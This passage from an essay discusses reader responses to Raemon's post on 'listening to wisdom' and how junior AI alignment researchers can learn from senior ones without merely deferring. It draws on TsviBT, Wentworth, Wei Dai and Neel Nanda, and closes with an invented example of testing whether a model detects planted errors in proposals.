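Another commenter, who plays chess, doubted that Wang's lesson could be conveyed in words. A player rated around 1500 to 1800 can beat or draw with everyone at an average high school, but gets crushed at their first tournament. Beginners' puzzles look easy to them, while puzzles for grandmasters look like practical jokes with no solution. After hundreds of hours of study, they lose to a ten-year-old prodigy who may become a grandmaster but will never beat Magnus Carlsen. The player is left feeling confidence, humility and compassion for less talented people, all at once. The commenter knew of no word for this feeling, and no way to acquire it without doing very well at some similar game.

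Raemon replied that a person who has gained confidence in one field and had a rude shock in another can probably imagine much of it. He also asked what someone with this combination of feelings would be right to do differently.

It's a good question, and he and Wang had run out of time to answer it. If the feeling changes no decisions, failing to pass it on does little harm. If it does change decisions, the Giver can describe them. The chess player could still say that the feeling guides people in situations nobody thought to describe, which no list of decisions could do.

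### Readers who found it useful

The essay also had admirers. LessWrong curated it, after some hesitation because Raemon is on the staff. In the curation notice, LessWrong praised it for conveying, at least a bit, a whole worldview, and advised readers to skim when they got bored. But if the anecdotes are the instructions, readers who skim them may miss the method. Another reader ranked the essay among their 25 favourite LessWrong posts and suggested that when students in the physics workshop insist a problem is impossible, the instructor should make "why is it impossible?" their next task. The reader had made progress on an idea of their own that way, and Raemon said he was already working on how to teach it.

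A 20-year-old reader who identified with the founder Raemon describes was less convinced. The reader said that advisers seldom knew enough about the reader's aims to be useful, and that the best advice had come from people who were not addressing the reader at all. The reader also didn't believe that burnout was real. Raemon answered by describing three kinds. The first is overwork, which leaves him foggy and exhausted for one to three weeks if he notices and stops. The second is overwork when other people depend on him and he can't stop, which feels much worse. The third affects some people who are stuck in a conflict or no longer believe in their work, and who can hardly do anything for months. These descriptions explain far more than "pace yourself" does. They also make the graduate student's mistake more understandable, because a tired and unproductive week is close to the mildest kind.

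Hugo L, then a master's student in education, gave the warmest response, calling the essay the most beneficial to daily life of the LessWrong posts they read in 2024. Hugo L adds that a Giver has to match the learner's stage, drawing on Grow's 1991 account of how students move from depending on a teacher to being interested, then involved, then self-directed. A dependent student will struggle if left to explore alone, while a competent one will resent being taught the basics. Hugo L thinks the people who dismiss wisdom are mostly in the middle two stages, and suggests asking them to find out who has tried their solution before and why it failed. The adviser in Raemon's second case could easily have tried this with the founder.

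When Raemon asked what gap the essay had filled, Hugo L said they hadn't been able to apply it fully until they combined it with their coursework. This is one person's account of their own improvement, and part of the credit goes to Grow. Hugo L has also used the idea in an argument about whether suffering is inevitable, telling another user that they had dismissed earlier thinkers, perhaps because they lacked skill at "listening to wisdom". The other user may simply have disagreed. Raemon's remark to PoignardAzur about prerequisite skills also risks treating disagreement as a lack of skill, though to a lesser degree.

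### The forecast

When Raemon published the essay, he saw more than a 65% chance that he would still think the model obviously useful a year later, though perhaps not in the way he then imagined. He estimates that his insights hold up only 10 to 30% of the time when they merely feel promising. This one felt more like working out a physics puzzle, where he expects to be right about 75% of the time.

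The forecast came due in December 2025, and Raemon doesn't seem to have said since whether it came true. Four comments on his Shortform, a page for brief posts, linked to the essay on 2 August 2025, eight months after it was published. This shows that people were still referring to the essay, but it is weak evidence that anyone had made the method work. The forecast was also easy to satisfy, because Raemon was judging his own prediction and the essay would count as useful "in some way" even if it had only made him try harder to listen, a benefit he reported the day he published it.

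## How can an alignment researcher learn from a senior one without simply deferring?

*Subskills of "Listening to Wisdom"* doesn't discuss how people learn AI alignment, the work of making AI systems do what humans want. Raemon comes closest in a comment below the essay, where he mentions TsviBT, an alignment researcher who had written that talking to people who build more capable AI takes something beyond ordinary empathy. So applying the essay to junior and senior researchers is an inference, though senior people in the field have described similar trouble with advice.

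John Wentworth, an alignment researcher whom others regularly ask to judge their project ideas, wrote down his principles in 2022. He thought the main one was to work directly on the field's most important problems. In his experience, would-be alignment researchers mostly looked for clever ways around the hard parts, most often by proposing that some future AI should solve them. He expected that people who weren't already convinced of this principle would have to learn it "the hard way", as he had.

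TsviBT describes almost the opposite failure. He has mentored newcomers at six organisations and programmes, and watched them go around workshops asking established experts, himself included, what was important and what they should work on. In *Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025), he says he never worked out how to make them see that they were "downloading a consensus to defer to", or see why this mattered.

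The listeners Wentworth and Raemon describe change too little, while the newcomers TsviBT describes change readily, but neither group learns the reasons behind what they are told. A mentor who pushes harder so that people do more than nod along may just get them to defer.

### What deference costs

Deferring to someone means adopting their judgement because they hold it. TsviBT's main complaint in *Dangers of deference* (2022) is that a deferred opinion comes without the detail behind it, so whoever adopts it can't use it well to decide what to do next or to recognise evidence against it. A newcomer who thinks a line of research is hopeless because a mentor said so doesn't know what result should change their mind. TsviBT also thinks deferring discourages people and makes them less curious, since new information seems pointless to someone who will go along with the expert anyway.

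In a group, people may also count the same evidence several times. Suppose one expert's opinion should double the odds that an approach will work, and nine other people repeat it without saying where they got it. A listener who starts at even odds and treats all ten opinions as independent ends up at 1,024 to 1 ($2^{10}$), when the evidence supports only 2 to 1.

In *The problem of graceful deference* (2025), TsviBT recalls working on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, in 2016. When people asked why, he explained how it might eventually help researchers set an AI's values. He now wishes he had said he worked on it mainly because Yudkowsky did, and because he found it interesting and knew mathematics. The explanation he gave was also true, but it hid how much he was relying on Yudkowsky. He suspects that this kind of deference led the field to put too much effort into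 technical research and too little into convincing everyone not to build artificial general intelligence (AGI).

Anyone can become an expert on a few questions, but not on most of the ones they care about, which range from vaccines to tariffs, so he doesn't conclude that people should stop deferring. They can at least be open about doing it. Someone who believes that alignment is hard might say that all the experts whose writing makes sense to them think so, but that they haven't tried it themselves. The listener then knows which part is the speaker's own judgement.

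If a critic objects, the speaker can name the expert and suggest that the critic argue with them. The speaker can also say what would end their trust in the expert, such as visible errors or a history of plausible arguments that turned out to be wrong. Buck Shlegeris, in *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models* (2020), recommends keeping track of which steps in an argument one is taking on faith. This is probably more useful to a researcher than just admitting to deference, because it gives them a list of what to check.

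### Could newcomers have judged for themselves?

Wei Dai, another long-time writer on AI risk, replied that he had thought parts of Yudkowsky's strategy were obviously mistaken at the time, and had argued against them in writing. For example, Yudkowsky had thought that a small team could win the race to AGI and make it safe, and hadn't worried enough that this goal would inspire competitors. He had also expected faster progress on problems such as decision theory. Dai argued that anyone planning a career in AI safety could have become an expert on these questions first.

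TsviBT answered that even one of those questions would take at least a career, and that he certainly couldn't have mastered them when he was starting out. He had told dozens of newcomers between about 2016 and 2019 to stop trying so hard to defer. But people and funders defer anyway, and he wanted to know how to make this less harmful. Dai asked why Yudkowsky could have become an expert from scratch when TsviBT couldn't, even with Yudkowsky's writings to build on. Dai also suggested that Yudkowsky was good at explaining the strategic background but less good at choosing a direction, and that people had wrongly deferred to him about direction. TsviBT thought that skill at explaining the background was strong evidence of skill at choosing a direction.

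The conversation went badly. TsviBT felt that Dai kept attributing to him a defence of deferring that he had never made, and banned him from his posts for negligent reading. He later withdrew that charge as unfair. Dai accepted that he had partly misunderstood, but pointed out that the post had said people didn't have to stop deferring. Both kept repeating the same points, TsviBT with growing irritation. Raemon treats this pattern as a cue to listen harder. A bystander tried paraphrasing Dai's argument, but only after the ban.

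Dai seems right about choosing a research direction, which people have years to examine and which affects everything they do afterwards. But as a general rule, his advice would leave newcomers with far too much to study before they could start. Later that month, TsviBT similarly advised alignment researchers to study what others have learned but defer as little as possible, and to be especially careful about background questions that determine what they go on to investigate.

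He also warns that people can use doubt to avoid listening. Some newcomers ask "Alignment to what?" because that is the easiest thing to question, and so avoid hearing a lesson someone is trying to teach them.

### Trying on a belief

People learn more from deferring when they can question the expert. A junior researcher who can ask why, and ask follow-up questions, picks up some of the expert's reasoning. Someone guessing from an article what its author would advise can't find out if the guess is wrong. In a comment on *Dangers of deference*, TsviBT suggested deferring to people about what their theory is, while leaving open whether it is true. He finds this difficult because he is reluctant to accept people's terms when he can't see how they use them consistently.

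Raemon's sandboxing is nearly the same idea. A colleague once told Raemon that he took other people's beliefs straight into his worldview without checking them or tracking where they came from. The colleague himself treated another person's worldview like a separate software package, and inspected the code before running any of it. Raemon didn't give this much weight until a few years later, when he was thinking about how to absorb lessons that might be confused or come from someone's trauma.

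Raemon suggests asking "what does Alice believe, and why?" before asking whether it's true. He also suggests that people notice when they recoil from an idea and decide whether to think about it now. The idea may be false or too complicated, or it may disturb a way of coping they still need.

Pre-grieving helps when the learner has something to lose. They imagine that a cherished belief is false. For a junior researcher, this might be the belief that their current project matters. They imagine what they would have to do and how they would feel, without accepting that the belief is false. Raemon finds that he can then think more clearly about whether it is. He recommends imagining several possible losses to avoid fixating on one.

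Sandboxing is also useful when a warning comes from fear. Friends have sometimes warned Raemon about a danger while obviously upset, and he couldn't tell whether he should take the danger more seriously or they needed to work through something themselves. He tries to ask what they might know that is true and helpful, even if they are overreacting. Similarly, a senior researcher who spent ten years on an approach that failed may warn others away from it because they learned why it can't work, or just because they find it painful to watch someone else try.

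Raemon worries that people will misuse these skills. He has seen groups tell so many powerful stories at once that newcomers questioned all their old beliefs faster than they could judge the new ones, and he warns that such stories are sometimes made up. He tells readers to be wary if a group also discourages ties with outsiders, deprives its members of sleep, or makes people feel bad for objecting to any part of its worldview.

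Raemon thinks even well-intentioned people could do themselves psychological harm. A younger person interested in "mental tech" told him they were pretty good at not being manipulated or hurt by it. This alarmed him because several people who later hurt themselves or others had said the same. He was planning an intense training community of his own and hoped the warning would encourage readers to keep an eye on what he did.

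A newcomer to alignment research may have few outsiders to consult, and the people best placed to tell them that their mentor is wrong may have learned from the same mentor. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how young safety researchers can train, get funding and publish their work without leaving the community.

### Whose judgement is right?

Sandboxing lets a researcher reconstruct Alice's conclusion without yet accepting it, whereas someone who merely defers to her can only repeat it. This only partly separates learning from deferring, because the researcher still has to decide whether Alice is right, and Raemon offers little help with that.

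Imagining Alice's experience vividly could even make the decision harder, because someone who does so may come to treat the lesson as their own experience and forget that it came from her. If Alice turns out to be wrong, they may not know which belief to revisit, whereas someone who had openly deferred to her would.

Alignment researchers have no source of correction as trustworthy as a chess program. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced researchers compare pairs of AI safety proposals. They estimate that the researchers agree with each other 77% of the time, compared with 50% if they chose at random. The researchers had first discussed their disagreements, and the figure includes only judgements in which they said they were strongly confident.

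Agreement also isn't the same as accuracy. As a simplified illustration, suppose that two researchers judge independently and that each is right with probability $p$. They agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2,$$

which is 0.77 if each is right about 87% of the time, but also if each is right about 13% of the time. Researchers who learned from the same people aren't independent either, so they could agree more often without being any more accurate.

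George Wang applied his sucker-punch analogy to researchers. He thinks many of them learn a few tools really well and publish whatever those tools can solve. Critical problems may need something else, he thinks, and researchers have no equivalent of the martial arts gym to show them this. A senior researcher in this position could sincerely teach a junior one that the problems worth solving are the ones that suit the senior researcher's own tools. Another reader replied that people with only one tool can still ask whether it suits the problem in front of them.

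Another commenter described research taste as highly trained implicit thoughts and emotions. They had spent almost two years thinking on and off about how misaligned goals might form in a developing AI system. Following their curiosity had seemed to work better than deliberate practice, and they wondered whether Raemon agreed. He said he didn't know, but suggested practising on a variety of shorter problems that feel impossible but have solutions, and noticing whether careful reasoning or taking a break worked better.

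This may well train a person's intuition, but it relies on practice problems with answers to check against. Senior researchers' taste has the same limitation, and will be most reliable on the kinds of problem where they found out whether they were right.

A researcher who defers to better-informed people still has to decide which of them to trust. *Why should I have opinions about AI timelines* (2026) describes the temptation to leave forecasts of AGI to people who have spent thousands more hours on them, but choosing forecasters with good track records over lab leaders with inside information is already a judgement about what matters. As an alternative, the essay half-jokingly suggests assigning a forecaster to each face of a die, rolling it, and planning a career around the result.

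### Questions from the mentor

Mentors can make it easier for people to disagree with them. Neel Nanda, who supervises research on how AI models work internally, recommends in *Socratic Persuasion* (2025) that advisers break an argument into one to three steps and turn each into a question. If an answer is unexpected, the adviser has missed something or the two have misunderstood each other.

In one of Nanda's invented cases, a mentee proposes a project with serious flaws. Nanda would first paraphrase the proposal, because a nervous newcomer might not correct him if he had misunderstood it. He would then ask specific questions, such as how long the mentee expects a particular step to take, or whether a result that excites them might have a boring explanation.

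A commenter on *Socratic Persuasion* said that questions like these would put them on "yellow alert for manipulative tricks". They would suspect that the manager had already decided what they should do and wanted them to think it was their own idea. Nanda replied that he thought his questions made his opinion clear. He expects the method to work less well without trust, some of which he thinks he can earn by changing his mind when someone raises a good objection.

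The commenter's worry applies even to a trustworthy mentor. Nanda finds that people engage with an argument more easily when they have produced its key steps themselves, but doing so could also make a deferred opinion feel independent. TsviBT's advice leaves learners more to work out. He wants mentors to be firm but very abstract with motivated learners, as a climbing coach might tell someone to try more varied methods without saying where to put their foot. The drawback is that people can easily agree with very abstract advice, such as "work on the most important problems", without taking it in.

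### Three responses to Wentworth's advice

In this invented example, a junior researcher plans to spend six months building a tool that uses an AI model to grade alignment proposals, hoping that a stronger model will later use it to find a solution. Wentworth tells them to work on the hard part directly.

A junior researcher who is only nodding along agrees that hard problems matter but asks no questions. They then add a paragraph about limitations to the proposal and build the tool as planned.

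If the researcher defers, they ask Wentworth what to work on instead and drop the tool for a topic from his research. Progress stalls after three months, and they can't tell whether to continue because they never learned what he expected the topic to achieve. Saying openly that they are following Wentworth would stop other people from counting their choice as a second opinion, but it wouldn't help them decide whether to continue.

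To absorb the lesson, they would have to ask when Wentworth avoided a hard part himself and how he noticed, and what someone who claimed to understand his advice would probably still get wrong. They would also have to ask whether he has seen a project go well after leaving the hard part to an AI, and what result would change his mind. They would write down the answers as Wentworth's view, and imagine giving up the tool before deciding whether to do it.

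Then the junior researcher tries to break their own plan. TsviBT recommends doing this repeatedly with complete proposals for safe AI, looking each time for the fundamental reason the proposal can't work. The junior researcher finds that the plan depends on the model detecting when a persuasive proposal is wrong, and that they can't check whether it does. Results from Baig and colleagues add to the worry, because Anthropic's model Fable 5 matched the experienced researchers' preferences only 60% of the time.

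The junior researcher therefore postpones the tool and spends six weeks planting errors in sound proposals to see whether the model finds them. If the model misses most of the errors, the researcher works on that problem next. If it reliably finds them, the researcher goes back to building the tool, having understood Wentworth's advice and decided against it for this project. The researcher could still be wrong, because they can plant only the kinds of error they already know how to recognise.
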